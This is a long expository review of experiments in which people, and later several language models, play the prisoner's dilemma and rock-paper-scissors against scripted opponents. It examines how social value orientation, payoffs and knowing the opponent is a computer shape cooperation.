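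Individualists, competitors and prosocials each cooperated most under a different condition. Individualists cooperated most with ordinary tit-for-tat, which immediately returned both cooperation and defection. Competitors cooperated most when the script was slow to retaliate, and prosocials when it was quick to return their cooperation. Parks and Rumble had predicted all three results.

The competitor's formula can explain the result for competitors, which looks odd because slow retaliation seems to invite more defection. Tit-for-two-tats, a well-known script that defects only after two defections in a row, shows how a delay can change what each type should do, though it may differ from the scripts Parks and Rumble used. Over 30 rounds against tit-for-two-tats, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, three simple plans give these totals.

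| Plan against tit-for-two-tats | Points (player, script) | Player's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate every time | 90, 90 | 0 |
| Defect every time | 38, 28 | 10 |
| Alternate, starting with defection | 120, 45 | 75 |

Alternating between cooperating and defecting never triggers retaliation, so a competitor has a reason to cooperate in half the rounds to keep the script cooperating and easy to exploit. An individualist also does best by alternating, and so cooperates less than with ordinary tit-for-tat. Under the prosocial formula, cooperating every time is still best, because alternating leaves the script with only 45 points.

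If competitors cooperated more in this example, they would be doing so to take more from the opponent later. A researcher who recorded only the rate of cooperation could easily conclude, wrongly, that they had become friendlier.

The timing of the changes also matters, because a test that stopped after five rounds could have missed them. Prosocials began to match uncooperative play as early as the second block of five rounds, and how competitors' cooperation changed over time depended on how quickly the script returned cooperation.

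### Tit-for-tat minus one

The formulas are most useful if they can predict how people will respond to a script nobody has tried. Van den Bergh and colleagues tested one such prediction by changing tit-for-tat very slightly.

Participants played a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which players choose how much to cooperate. In each round, both players receive 10 coins and decide how many to give away, and the experimenters double whatever a player gives. Ordinary tit-for-tat and tit-for-tat minus one both open with 6 coins. After that, ordinary tit-for-tat gives what the participant gave in the previous round, and tit-for-tat minus one gives one coin fewer.

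A participant still earns much more by cooperating. One who gives g coins in every round keeps 10 − g and receives 2(g − 1), for a total of 8 + g. The script keeps 11 − g and receives 2g, for a total of 11 + g. Giving everything therefore earns the participant 18 coins a round and the script 21, while each gets 10 if the participant gives nothing.

Van den Bergh and colleagues expected individualists, who care only about their own total, to cooperate with both scripts. Each extra coin given costs them 1 now and brings back 2 in the next round, and the script's 3-coin advantage shouldn't matter to them.

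In the first experiment, 57 students played ten rounds against each script, and their pay depended on the coins they collected. Nine students fitted no orientation and only 2 were competitors, so the analysis compares 32 prosocials (less one outlier) with 14 individualists. In the second experiment, 82 students, including 42 prosocials and 19 individualists, played 20 rounds against tit-for-tat minus one. The script then switched, unannounced, to ordinary tit-for-tat for another 20 rounds. The table shows the average number of coins per round by which each group raised or lowered its giving.

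| Change in coins given, per round | First experiment: tit-for-tat | First experiment: minus one | Second experiment: minus one | Second experiment: after the switch to tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prosocials | +0.20 | −0.27 | −0.10 | +0.12 |
| Individualists | +0.15 | −0.48 | −0.16 | +0.22 |

Individualists cut their giving when the script gave fewer coins than they did, though cutting it cost them money. In the first experiment, they cut it faster than prosocials did. In the second experiment, the difference in speed was not significant, but individualists were giving fewer coins than prosocials by rounds 15 to 20.

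A general unwillingness to cooperate can't be the reason, because individualists increased their giving against ordinary tit-for-tat in both experiments. After the switch in the second they did so faster than prosocials. (They also had more room to increase it, since they were giving less by then.)

Van den Bergh and colleagues conclude that individualists dislike getting less than the other player. This fits the pattern, but the dislike would have to be strong. Suppose an individualist values a round at the coins they get, minus v for each coin they fall behind. Giving everything is then worth 18 − 3v a round and giving nothing is worth 10, so giving nothing is better only if v is above 2.67.

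Cutting back gradually is also a strange way to pursue equality, at least if the participant stops partway. A participant who settles at 4 coins instead of 6 earns 2 coins less per round and still finishes 3 behind the script. The two players finish a round even only if the participant stops giving permanently or cuts by exactly one coin each round, which makes the participant's gift equal to the script's. Participants actually cut by much less, so they reduced the gap but didn't close it.

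Another explanation is that participants were bargaining. They believed they were playing a person, and someone who cares only about money might hold back for a while in the hope of a better offer. That is more plausible in the early rounds than in round 20, after the other player has undercut every offer. The experiments did not record what participants thought of the other player, so they can't rule out bargaining.

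Prosocials don't fit their formula here either. With equal weight on the joint total and the gap, giving everything is worth 18 + 21 − 3 = 36 and giving nothing is worth 20, so they should have cooperated fully. The weight on the gap would have to be above 6.3 to reverse this, more than ten times the 0.6 that was enough to explain their response to always-defect. Van den Bergh and colleagues suggest that equality is the stronger motive against the undercutting script and the joint total is the stronger motive against tit-for-tat. That accounts for the data, but it makes the formula less useful for prediction, because a researcher would need to know which motive a new script will bring out.

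Other research they cite points to a similar sensitivity. In a 2002 study by Parks, Rumble and Posey, tit-for-tat failed to produce cooperation when the payoffs were unequal. People who received the smaller amounts became uncooperative, and those who received the larger amounts became very cooperative. Preferences also depend on how people see the options. People rate $500 each as more satisfying than $600 for themselves and $800 for someone else when they judge the two separately, but choose the second option when they see both together.

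Part of the problem may be how researchers identify individualists. In the nine-item test that Van den Bergh and colleagues used, a typical question offers 480 points for oneself and 80 for the other person, 540 and 280, or 480 each. Individualists choose the 540 and end up well ahead. No option leaves the chooser with less than the other person, so the test can't distinguish people who don't care what others get from people who accept inequality only when they aren't the ones with less. Van den Bergh and colleagues propose adding an option such as 480 for oneself and 540 for the other. This would also separate prosocials who want the largest joint total from those who want equality, since both now choose 480 each.

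## How large is the effect of motives, and when does it weaken?

The experiments that set prosocials, individualists and competitors against the same scripts were small, and their results conflicted on which group cooperates with which script. Many other studies have measured people's orientation and then recorded how often they cooperate. Most did not compare scripts, so they can't directly resolve the conflict, but they give a firmer estimate of how much motives matter and help show when motives matter less.

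### From correlations to cooperation rates

Three meta-analyses, which pool the results of earlier studies, agree fairly well. *Social Value Orientation and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Balliet, Parks and Joireman, 2009) combined 82 studies and found an average correlation of 0.30 between orientation and cooperation. (A social dilemma is a game, such as the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting but everyone does better if all cooperate.) *Social Value Orientation, Expectations, and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Pletzer, Balliet and colleagues, 2018) found a correlation of 0.32 in 39 studies with 5,521 participants.

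The largest of the three, *Personality and Prosocial Behavior* (Thielmann, Spadaro and Balliet, 2020), compared 51 personality traits in six kinds of game. Social value orientation had the strongest link to behavior, with a correlation of 0.26 over all games (248 samples) and 0.28 in social dilemmas. Part of its lead may come from how researchers measure it, which is by asking people to divide points with a stranger. That task is already much like a game, whereas researchers measure most other traits with questionnaires.

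As an illustration, suppose that half of the players are prosocial and that half of all players cooperate in a single round. The correlation then equals the difference in cooperation rates between prosocial players and the others. The rates in this table are calculated from these assumptions, not taken from the meta-analyses.

| Estimate | Correlation | Prosocials who cooperate | Others who cooperate |
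|---|---|---|---|
| Balliet and colleagues, all studies | 0.30 | 65% | 35% |
| Balliet and colleagues, unpaid participants | 0.39 | 69.5% | 30.5% |
| Balliet and colleagues, paid participants | 0.23 | 61.5% | 38.5% |
| Thielmann and colleagues, social dilemmas | 0.28 | 64% | 36% |

A gap of 30 percentage points is large for a group but doesn't help much in predicting what any one person will do. If we pick one prosocial and one non-prosocial player at random, only the prosocial player cooperates in 42% of pairs, only the non-prosocial player in 12%, and both make the same choice in the other 46%.

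The same gap also implies that a group's average cooperation is not very sensitive to its mix of types. Raising the share of prosocials from 40% to 60% would raise it by only 6 points, if each type kept behaving the same way.

The meta-analyses differ on whether paying participants weakens the effect. Balliet and colleagues found a clearly weaker effect among paid participants, as one would expect if people find it easier to be kind when no money is at stake. Thielmann and colleagues found that the effect of social value orientation did not differ significantly between 53 samples that played for hypothetical stakes and 169 that played for real ones. Their comparison is larger and adjusts for game type, group size and repeated play, so payment probably matters less than Balliet and colleagues' 2009 figures suggest. But it also includes games that are not social dilemmas, so the two results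 aren't strictly comparable.

### An average effect is not moderation

These averages don't show whether motives change how people respond to a script. If 65% of prosocials and 35% of everyone else cooperated whichever script they faced, motives would have a large effect on cooperation but would not moderate the effect of the script. Generalisation is at risk when the gap between the two groups widens or narrows with the situation.

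The gap varies between studies. Thielmann and colleagues estimate that a new study could find a correlation anywhere from about 0 to 0.53. Under the table's assumptions, that range corresponds to anything from no difference to 76.5% against 23.5%. About three quarters of the variation between samples reflects real differences between the studies, and the rest is chance.

The size of the effect depends largely on whether the game lets a player exploit someone. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum and the other accepts or rejects, and a rejection leaves both with nothing. The responder cannot profit at the proposer's expense, and orientation had essentially no relation to what responders did (−0.03). In the trust game, one player sends money, the experimenter multiplies it, and the receiver decides how much to return. Orientation was most strongly related to behavior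 among these receivers (0.40), although that figure comes from only six samples.

The receiver already knows that the other player has cooperated and can keep the proceeds without risk. Someone playing against an always-cooperate script is in much the same position once they recognize the pattern, and in the 1975 experiment this was the script that separated all three types of player.

### What people expect of their opponent

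Prosocials may cooperate more partly because they expect more cooperation. Pletzer and colleagues tested this by combining the correlations of orientation with expectations (0.21), expectations with cooperation (0.63), and orientation with cooperation (0.32). In their model, about 0.12 of the 0.32 runs through expectations and about 0.20 doesn't, so expectations account for a little under 40% of the link between orientation and cooperation.

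If that is right, playing against a script should weaken the effect of motives as the game goes on. After seeing an always-defect script defect ten times, a prosocial player has no more reason to expect cooperation than an individualist. Only the part of the effect that doesn't depend on expectations should then remain.

Balliet and colleagues expected motives to have a larger effect in one-shot games than in repeated ones, but they didn't find this. One possible reason is that differences between people can grow over repeated rounds when the opponent is another person. A prosocial player's early cooperation may lead a live partner to cooperate, which keeps the player's expectations high, while an individualist's early defection may lead the partner to defect, which lowers the individualist's expectations. Scripts that always cooperate or always defect can't produce this feedback, so results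 from live pairs may overstate the effect of motives in late rounds against them.

The split also assumes that expectations cause cooperation. People who have decided to defect may instead tell themselves that the other player would have defected too. Pletzer and colleagues reply that the correlation is equally strong whether researchers ask about expectations before or after the choice. This is only weak evidence against that explanation, because participants can decide before anyone asks about their expectations.

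They also found no significant difference between what competitors and individualists expected of other people. Individualists cooperate with tit-for-tat, so if competitors defect against it because they expect less of other people, their expectations should be lower than individualists'. The estimate of the difference is very imprecise, however, because competitors are rare and some of the studies had only two of them.

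Pletzer and colleagues grouped individualists and competitors together and found that the cooperation they expected from others correlated with their own at 0.58, not significantly below the 0.68 for prosocials. This does not fit easily with the usual definitions, under which individualists and competitors should have no reason to cooperate in a single round just because they expect the other player to, since that is when defection pays best. Perhaps many people who test as selfish are willing to return a favor, or perhaps they assume that others will make the same choice they have already made.

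### When cooperation pays anyway

In the 1975 pattern, individualists and prosocials both cooperate with tit-for-tat, presumably because cooperation is also the most profitable plan. If so, generosity should predict cooperation only where cooperating is less profitable than the alternatives.

In *Who cooperates in repeated games*, Dreber, Fudenberg and Rand (2014) tested this with people playing each other. In each round, a player could pay 2 units to give the partner 3, 4, 5 or 8 units, depending on the treatment. After every round there was a 7 in 8 chance of another, so a match lasted about eight rounds on average. The computer reversed each intended move with a probability of 1 in 8. Players knew when their own move had been reversed but not when their partner's had.

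After about 11 matches with different partners, each player played a dictator game, dividing $6 between themselves and a stranger who had no say. The average gift was $1.07, and 45% of players gave something. Dreber and colleagues then compared these gifts with play in the last four matches, when players had some experience.

In the treatment with the smallest benefit, the only equilibrium, where neither player could gain by changing strategy alone, was for both to always defect. In that treatment, people who gave money cooperated more, by an estimated 16 percentage points (p = 0.045). In the other three treatments, where cooperation could be an equilibrium, the estimated difference was about 4 points, too small to distinguish from zero. People who kept the whole $6 were more likely to play always-defect in the smallest-benefit treatment (p = 0.016) but, if anything, less likely to play it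 in the other three (p = 0.059).

The accidental moves matter a good deal here. Suppose nobody makes mistakes and a player faces grim trigger, which never forgives a defection. Even in the least favorable treatment, with a benefit of 3 units, cooperating would then earn more than defecting, because it yields 1 unit a round for about eight rounds, while defecting yields 3 units once and nothing afterwards. Most scripts make no mistakes, so testing against them can make cooperation look more profitable, and motives less important, than they would be with partners who do.

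The evidence is weaker than the two headline results suggest. Finding a significant effect in one treatment and an insignificant one in the others does not show that the effects differ. When Dreber and colleagues tested the difference, it was significant only after they adjusted for individual characteristics such as age, gender and field of study (p = 0.019). The treatment with the smallest benefit had only 72 players, in three sessions. Because the partners were people, how often someone cooperated overall also depended on whom they met. First-round moves avoid that problem, but without the same adjustments, giving did not significantly predict them in any treatment.

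The dictator game also doesn't distinguish individualists from competitors, because both keep the full $6, the individualist to earn more and the competitor to finish further ahead. The experiment supports the claim that selfish and generous people behave alike when cooperation is profitable, but it doesn't show how competitors behave, and they are the ones who defected against tit-for-tat in 1975.

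More precise formulas for people's motives did not help either. Dreber and colleagues tried one that subtracts 2 points for each point a player falls behind and 0.6 for each point they get ahead. In the treatment with the largest benefit, it ranks tit-for-tat well above tit-for-two-tats, which waits for two defections before it retaliates. The two strategies earned almost the same amount of money, with tit-for-two-tats slightly ahead. An estimated 20% of players used tit-for-two-tats and 7% used tit-for-tat. Money doesn't explain everything, though, because more people always defected than earnings would predict.

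### Can competitors learn?

Experience may explain why selfish players did so well at cooperating. By the last four matches, they had met several partners and seen how defection reduced their payoffs. The participants in the 1975 experiment had 30 rounds to learn how one script worked.

How practice affects competitors depends on which of the reasons described earlier made them defect. Practice could teach them that tit-for-tat copies their previous move, but not which round will be the last.

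Tracking cooperation over time would be more informative than averaging it over all rounds. If competitors began to cooperate halfway through, their early defections would be at least partly due to a lack of skill. If they kept defecting after many matches with a known ending, the case for a real difference in motive would be stronger. Dreber and colleagues did not measure competitiveness, so their results can't show which of these happens.

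### How the payoffs change the effect

Two games can both be prisoner's dilemmas and yet offer very different temptations. A common way to compare them is the K index:

K = (R − P) / (T − S)

R is what each player gets for mutual cooperation, and P is what each gets for mutual defection. T is the payoff for defecting against a cooperator, and S is what that cooperator gets. A low K means a strong conflict between the players, with a lot to gain by defecting. The game with T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0 has a K of (3 − 1) / (5 − 0) = 0.4, which is also the average in the studies that Thielmann and colleagues collected.

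They found that traits reflecting concern for others, including social value orientation, predicted cooperation better when K was low. Across the whole group of traits, the correlation with cooperation fell by about 0.08 when K rose from 0.2 to 0.6. The dictator-game results are consistent with this, since K was 0.2 in the treatment where generosity predicted cooperation and between 0.33 and 0.6 in the others.

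Competitiveness showed the opposite pattern, as competitive people differed most from others when K was high and they had little to gain by defecting. Thielmann and colleagues suggest that people with little concern for others may cause discord even when getting along requires little sacrifice.

Together these two patterns may explain why individualists in the Amsterdam experiment cooperated with always-cooperate as readily as prosocials did. Players there chose among versions of the game with K from 0.04 to 0.68. Against always-cooperate, they mostly chose versions with a high K, in which an individualist had much less to gain by defecting. A competitor had the same amount to gain in every version, because defecting against a cooperator always produced a lead of 100 points and cooperating produced none. Competitors did cooperate less than the other two groups.

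This explanation came after the results. Van Lange and Visser's own explanation is that players wanted to stay on good terms with a partner who could choose the next version. An experiment that varied K without giving the partner that choice could distinguish between the two explanations.

Not every study finds that payoffs and personality interact. In *Behavioral Consistency within the Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, Haesevoets, Reinders Folmer and colleagues gave the same people a series of single-round dilemmas. They varied the size of the stakes, whether the two players' payoffs were equal, and how sharply the players' interests conflicted. Payoffs and personality mattered about equally, but neither changed the effect of the other, which favors generalisation.

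The two findings conflict less than they seem to. An interaction as small as the one in the meta-analysis is easy to miss in a single experiment. Some of the changes to the game, such as doubling every payoff, also leave K unchanged. And people who see many versions of a game in a row may stick to one policy to be consistent, which would hide differences that appear when each person sees only one version.

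Motives may also matter only in some dilemmas. Moisan, Ten Brincke and colleagues (2018), in *Not all Prisoner's Dilemma games are equal*, had people repeatedly play different dilemmas and identified three regions. In one, cooperation did not depend on social preferences. In another, nice people could be exploited, and in the third, being nice was consistently rewarded.

A simple calculation shows how players with different motives can behave alike under some payoffs. Suppose a player values each point for the other player at a fraction *a* of a point for themselves. In a single round where cooperating takes *c* points from the player and gives the other *b*, the player cooperates if *a* is greater than *c/b*. This threshold is 0.67 when *b* is 1.5 times *c*, and 0.25 when *b* is 4 times *c*. If hardly anyone in the sample exceeds the threshold, or nearly everyone does, the players will behave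 alike despite having different values. A test that finds no effect of motives may therefore have used payoffs that set the threshold too high or too low for the sample, and a modest change to them could reveal the differences.

### The same person in different games

Motives help predict behavior only if people act on them consistently. Thielmann and colleagues report from earlier research that people behave similarly when they play the same game twice, with correlations of about 0.70 to 0.80. The correlation falls to about 0.40 between different games.

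Haesevoets, Reinders Folmer and Van Hiel (2015) compared the same people's choices in seven games, including the prisoner's dilemma, the dictator game and the trust game. The average correlation was even lower, at 0.22, so behavior in one game accounted for about 5% of the variation in another. Some pairs of games showed no significant correlation. They therefore questioned whether all such games make people feel a conflict between self-interest and concern for others.

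People were considerably more consistent in the series of prisoner's dilemmas described above, where only the payoffs changed. So a result from one prisoner's dilemma is a reasonable guide to the same person's behavior in another, but a poor guide to how they will bargain or repay trust. Part of the inconsistency between games arises even when people's motives are stable, because some games leave little room for those motives to affect behavior. For example, a prosocial has little reason to act differently from an individualist when accepting or rejecting an ultimatum.

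### Does it matter whether the opponent seems human?

In most of the scripted experiments described so far, participants thought they were playing a person. The large meta-analysis by Thielmann and colleagues also included only studies in which participants interacted with other people or believed they did, and it excluded studies in which they knew they were playing a computer or robot. Its correlation of 0.26 therefore estimates how motives affect people's behavior toward partners they believe are human.

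Hiding from participants that their opponent is a computer doesn't seem to distort that relation much. Social value orientation predicted behavior about equally well in 113 samples where experimenters deceived participants and 128 where they did not. Deception here includes false information about anything in the game, such as the pay, so the comparison is only an indirect test of hidden scripts. Three of the 36 traits compared did predict behavior differently under deception, but chance alone would produce about two such differences at the usual 5% threshold.

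March's review found that people tend to act more selfishly when they know the opponent is a computer. That average doesn't show which people change. If we assume that a prosocial cares about a person's points but not a program's, the prosocial formula from the previous section reduces to the player's own total, so the prosocial should play exactly like an individualist.

Telling prosocials that their opponent is a computer should greatly reduce their cooperation if the script always cooperates, because their best plan would switch from steady cooperation to steady defection. It should have almost no effect if the script plays tit-for-tat, since cooperation would remain the better plan until the last round. Competitors are harder to predict because some people enjoy beating a machine.

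If the prediction is right, labelling the opponent as a computer would lower everyone's cooperation. It could also remove the difference between prosocials and individualists that otherwise appears against an always-cooperate opponent. A study with a labelled computer might then find that motives don't matter, a result that would hold for computer opponents but not for human ones.

Participants may realize they are playing against a script even if nobody tells them. Hardly any real person would go on cooperating after ten defections in a row, so participants playing against an always-cooperate script have good reason to become suspicious. If a fifth of the prosocials realized this and began to play like individualists, the measured gap between the two groups would shrink by a fifth. It is worth asking participants afterwards what they thought they were playing against, and reporting the results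 separately for those who guessed it was a script.

### Where a scripted result carries over best

A result is most likely to hold for a new group of people when players benefit from cooperating with the script, they have had time to discover this, and few of them are competitors. Tit-for-tat in a long game with a large benefit from cooperation comes closest to meeting these conditions. Results against always-cooperate are much less likely to hold, because self-interest favors defection and the result depends heavily on how many players resist it. Results against always-defect are fairly likely to hold, since almost everyone eventually stops cooperating.

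The new situation should also have similar payoffs to the old one, and participants should have the same belief about whether the opponent is human. Average cooperation in a large group will usually carry over better than a prediction about one person. The evidence for these conditions comes mostly from games in which people played with other people, or thought they did, and from studies that varied one feature at a time. Each condition is therefore better supported on its own than in combination with the others.

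People with different motives respond to tit-for-tat in the same way, so results from it carry over to other groups but reveal little about those motives. A researcher who wants to know whether cooperative players would exploit a defenceless opponent has to use a script like always-cooperate, and must then expect the answer to differ from one group to the next.

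## Do different language models respond differently to the same script?

A player who defects against a script that always cooperates may just be maximizing their score. Defection reveals more about the player when it lowers their score. In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014) tested people against four scripts that all make steady cooperation the most profitable plan but divide the gains very differently. Language models have since played against the same four scripts, so the human results serve as a baseline.

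### Scripts that fix how the gains are shared

The four scripts are zero-determinant strategies, a family that William Press and Freeman Dyson described in 2012. (The name refers to a step in their proof, which sets a determinant to zero.) A script of this kind looks only at the previous round and cooperates with a probability that depends on what both players did in it. With the right probabilities, the two players' long-run average scores must fall on a straight line, whatever the other player does:

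player's score − l = s × (script's score − l)

Here l is what the script earns against a copy of itself, and s is the number of points the player gains for each point the script gains. Extortionate scripts set l to the payoff for mutual defection (1 point in the usual game) and take the larger share of everything above it. Generous scripts set l to the payoff for mutual cooperation (3 points) and bear the larger share of any shortfall below it.

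The table shows how often each script cooperates after each possible outcome of the previous round.

| Script | s | First round | After both cooperated | After only the script cooperated | After only the player cooperated | After both defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong extortion | 1/3 | 0% | 69.2% | 0% | 53.8% | 0% |
| Mild extortion | 2/3 | 0% | 85.7% | 0% | 78.6% | 0% |
| Mild generosity | 2/3 | 100% | 100% | 7.7% | 100% | 15.4% |
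| Strong generosity | 1/3 | 100% | 100% | 18.2% | 100% | 36.4% |

Suppose a player always cooperates with the strong extortion script, and let c be the share of rounds in which the script cooperates. The script cooperates in 69.2% of the rounds that follow its own cooperation and 53.8% of those that follow its own defection, so c = 0.692c + 0.538(1 − c) and c ≈ 0.636. The player earns 3 points when the script cooperates and 0 when it defects, an average of 1.91 per round. The script earns 3 points when it cooperates and 5 when it defects, an average of 3.73. The script therefore earns 2.73 more than the mutual-defection payoff of 1, three times the player's gain of 0.91.

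The same calculation for other plans gives these long-run averages per round.

| Player's plan | Strong extortion (player, script) | Strong generosity (player, script) |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate every time | 1.91, 3.73 | 3, 3 |
| Flip a coin each round | 1.52, 2.56 | 2.69, 2.06 |
| Defect every time | 1, 1 | 2.23, 0.69 |

A player earns 0.91 points more per round by cooperating than by defecting against the strong extortion script, and 0.77 more against the strong generosity script. A player who understood both scripts and cared only about its own score would cooperate fully with both. But a player who dislikes falling behind has a reason to resist extortion. If being one point behind is as bad as losing v points, cooperating with strong extortion is worth 1.91 − 1.82v per round and defecting is worth 1, so the player should defect when v is above 0.5. For mild extortion, the threshold is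 2.

### How people responded

Hilbe and colleagues had 60 biology students play 60 rounds for money, each against one of the four scripts. The students didn't know how long the game would last or whether their opponent was a computer. They cooperated in 34.2% of rounds against the extortionate scripts and 67.7% against the generous ones. In the last ten rounds, a third of the students facing extortionate scripts never cooperated, compared with one of the 30 facing generous scripts. The extortionate scripts outscored their human opponents but earned less than the generous scripts.

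The students may have been punishing unfairness, or they may not have worked out that cooperating would earn them more. Hilbe and colleagues favor the first explanation, partly because the scripts were equally complex and offered similar rewards for cooperating. More than half of the students also said that equality had affected their decisions. But the extortionate scripts are harder to learn from. After mutual defection, they never restart cooperation by themselves, while strong generosity does so about a third of the time. A student stuck in mutual defection with an extortionate script had to cooperate first, and earn less in that round, to find out that the script would respond.

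*Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2016) separated the two explanations better. The researchers assigned 256 students to play against a strongly extortionate or strongly generous script for 60 or 500 rounds, and told only some of them that the opponent was a fixed computer program. Students who were told this and played 500 rounds cooperated 68.4% of the time with the extortionate script and 64.5% with the generous one, a difference well within chance. In the other three combinations of game length and information about the opponent, students cooperated significantly more with the generous script.

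Time alone was therefore not enough to make people cooperate more with extortion. Among students who played 500 rounds without being told about the program, cooperation with extortion fell as the game went on. Knowing about the program wasn't enough either, at least within 60 rounds. Most likely, slow learning and a concern for fairness both contributed to the original result. They may also reinforce each other, since a person who answers every defection with a defection rarely sees how much they could have earned by continuing to cooperate.

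In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* (2019), people also often defected against human partners who played like extortioners, although they would have earned more by cooperating fully.

### Five small models against the same scripts

*SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026) tested five small open-weight language models against the four scripts. Three were reasoning models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. The other two were instruction-tuned models, which are trained to follow requests and usually answer more directly. Each model played 50 games of 30 rounds against each script. The prompt gave the exact number of rounds and told the model to maximize its total score, but did not say what kind of opponent the model had.

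Jung and colleagues used two measures:

- Regime discrimination is the cooperation rate with the generous scripts minus the rate with the extortionate ones.
- The conditional cooperation drop is the cooperation rate after both sides cooperated minus the rate after the model cooperated and the script defected.

| Model | Type | Regime discrimination | Conditional cooperation drop |
|---|---|---|---|
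| Qwen3-8B | Reasoning | +0.53 | +0.93 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Reasoning | +0.33 | +0.47 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | Reasoning | +0.02 | +0.09 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Instruction-tuned | +0.07 | +0.14 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Instruction-tuned | −0.12 | −0.28 |

The models responded differently to the same scripts. After a betrayal, Qwen almost always stopped cooperating, while Llama became more likely to cooperate. For comparison, the students in Hilbe and colleagues' study would score about +0.34 on regime discrimination, close to DeepSeek's score.

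Jung and colleagues emphasize the contrast between reasoning models, which average +0.29 on regime discrimination and +0.49 on the drop, and instruction-tuned models, which average −0.03 and −0.07. But reasoning models' scores on regime discrimination range from +0.02 to +0.53, a wider gap than that between the two averages, and Olmo, a reasoning model, scores below Gemma, an instruction-tuned model, on both measures. With only three models in one group and two in the other, the label "reasoning model" is a poor basis for predicting how a sixth model would play. The two types also received different output instructions, so even a consistent difference between them might not come from their training.

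An agent can also score high while playing poorly. An agent playing tit-for-tat would cooperate in every round with strong generosity and in only about 7% of 30 rounds with strong extortion. It would score about 0.93 for regime discrimination on that pair of scripts and a perfect 1 for the drop. But it would earn about 32 points against strong extortion, while an agent that always cooperated would earn about 55. An agent that understood the scripts and followed the instruction to maximize its total would cooperate with all four until the last round, so it would score close to zero on discrimination.

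A score near zero is just as ambiguous. An agent that always cooperates, one that always defects and one that flips a coin all score zero. The students in Wang and colleagues' study who played 500 rounds and knew they faced a program scored almost the same (−0.04). Jung and colleagues attribute the low scores of instruction-tuned models to "passive compliance", but successful learning could produce the same scores. Llama's tendency to cooperate after a betrayal is better evidence for their explanation, though Gemma doesn't show this tendency.

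### One added sentence

Qwen's written reasoning suggests why it defected so often. In one example, it calculated that if the opponent cooperates with probability p, cooperating earns 3p on average and defecting earns 4p + 1, so defecting is better whatever p is. This is correct for a single round, but the calculation treats p as fixed, even though Qwen's move affects how likely the script is to cooperate in the next round.

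Jung and colleagues then added a sentence to the prompt, reminding the model that the best move in a single round may not lead to the highest total. Qwen's regime discrimination rose from +0.53 to +0.80, while Llama's barely changed, from −0.12 to −0.10. Their summary table obscures both changes because it lists each model's new score beside its group's old average. Qwen's improvement looks nearly twice as large as it was because the average for the reasoning group was only +0.29. The table also makes Llama appear to have moved away from zero, although it moved slightly toward it.

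The sentence added no information about the payoffs, so Qwen was already able to cooperate more successfully than it had. Jung and colleagues conclude that its thinking was too short-term. That explains why Qwen now kept cooperating with the generous scripts. It doesn't explain why cooperation with the extortionate scripts still collapsed quickly, since cooperating with them also pays in the long run. Qwen may have refused to accept an unfair share, or it may never have discovered that these scripts would respond to cooperation. It may also have taken the sentence as a hint that the experimenters wanted more cooperation.

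Another part of the study suggests that instruction-tuned models can respond to what an opponent is like if the prompt makes it obvious. In single-round games, Jung and colleagues showed the models a short record of the opponent's past moves and a score summarizing it. Instruction-tuned models cooperated about 37 percentage points more with opponents who had good records than with those who had bad ones, and reasoning models cooperated 53 points more. So instruction-tuned models probably aren't indifferent to how an opponent behaves, even though they responded similarly to the different scripts. They may have trouble inferring an opponent's behavior from a history of play.

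### Larger models

The five models have 7 to 12 billion parameters, so stronger systems may not have the same difficulties. Affonso tested nine larger ones, which he calls frontier models, only against scripts. Their results are easier to compare with one another than with those of his other 16 models, which also played live opponents.

The table shows four of the nine. The first two columns of figures combine results from ten kinds of cooperation game, and the last column gives cooperation in the final round of ten-round games.

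| Model | Cooperation after opponent cooperated | Cooperation after opponent defected | Cooperation in round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% | 56.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.7% | 4.1% | 58.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.5% | 2.8% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

All four cooperate far more after cooperation than after defection, so none shows Llama's pattern. Each would probably cooperate more with a friendly script than with a hostile one.

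The Claude and Gemini models differ most clearly in the last round. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in more than half of cases in each of the first nine rounds, but never in the tenth. The prompt stated the length of the game, so an individualist would play this way against tit-for-tat. A test that hid the length of the game, or dropped the last round to avoid end effects, would miss this difference.

Affonso also divides models that return cooperation into "strict reciprocators", which include most of the Claude models, and "grudge-holders", which include the Gemini 3 models. The evidence for this distinction is weak. He counts GPT-4.1 as a strict reciprocator, but it cooperated after only 1.5% of defections, less often than Gemini 3 Pro. Each frontier model also played each script only once in each game, so a difference of two or three percentage points could easily be chance.

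### A game where motives matter less

In the prisoner's dilemma, a low score can reflect poor play or a willingness to give up points. Rock-paper-scissors removes much of that ambiguity. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Zheng, Zhou and Wang, 2025) used a version in which the two players' points always add up to 4. A player can gain only at the other's expense, so individualists and competitors want the same thing, though a player who wanted equality would aim for ties.

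Zheng and colleagues tested six models at rock-paper-scissors against two scripts that follow simple rules. A player "upgrades" by switching to the move that beats their last move, such as from rock to paper, and "downgrades" by switching to the move that loses to their last move, such as from rock to scissors.

- Win-stay/lose-upgrade repeats a winning move and upgrades after a loss.
- Win-downgrade/lose-stay downgrades after a win and repeats a losing move.

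The table gives average wins minus losses.

| Player | Against win-stay/lose-upgrade | Against win-downgrade/lose-stay |
|---|---|---|
| People | +2.01 | +6.42 |
| Average of six models | +4.50 | −6.44 |
| GPT-4o | +12.33 | −6.33 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | +7.00 | −20.33 |
| Claude 3.7 | +6.00 | +0.67 |
| o1 | +5.33 | −6.00 |
| Claude 3.5 | 0.00 | −1.00 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −3.67 | −5.67 |

Models did better than people against win-stay/lose-upgrade and much worse against win-downgrade/lose-stay. DeepSeek-R1 had the second-best result against the first script and the worst against the second. GPT-4o's score dropped by 18.66 between the two scripts. If Claude 3.7's score had dropped by the same amount, it would have scored −12.66 against win-downgrade/lose-stay, but it scored +0.67.

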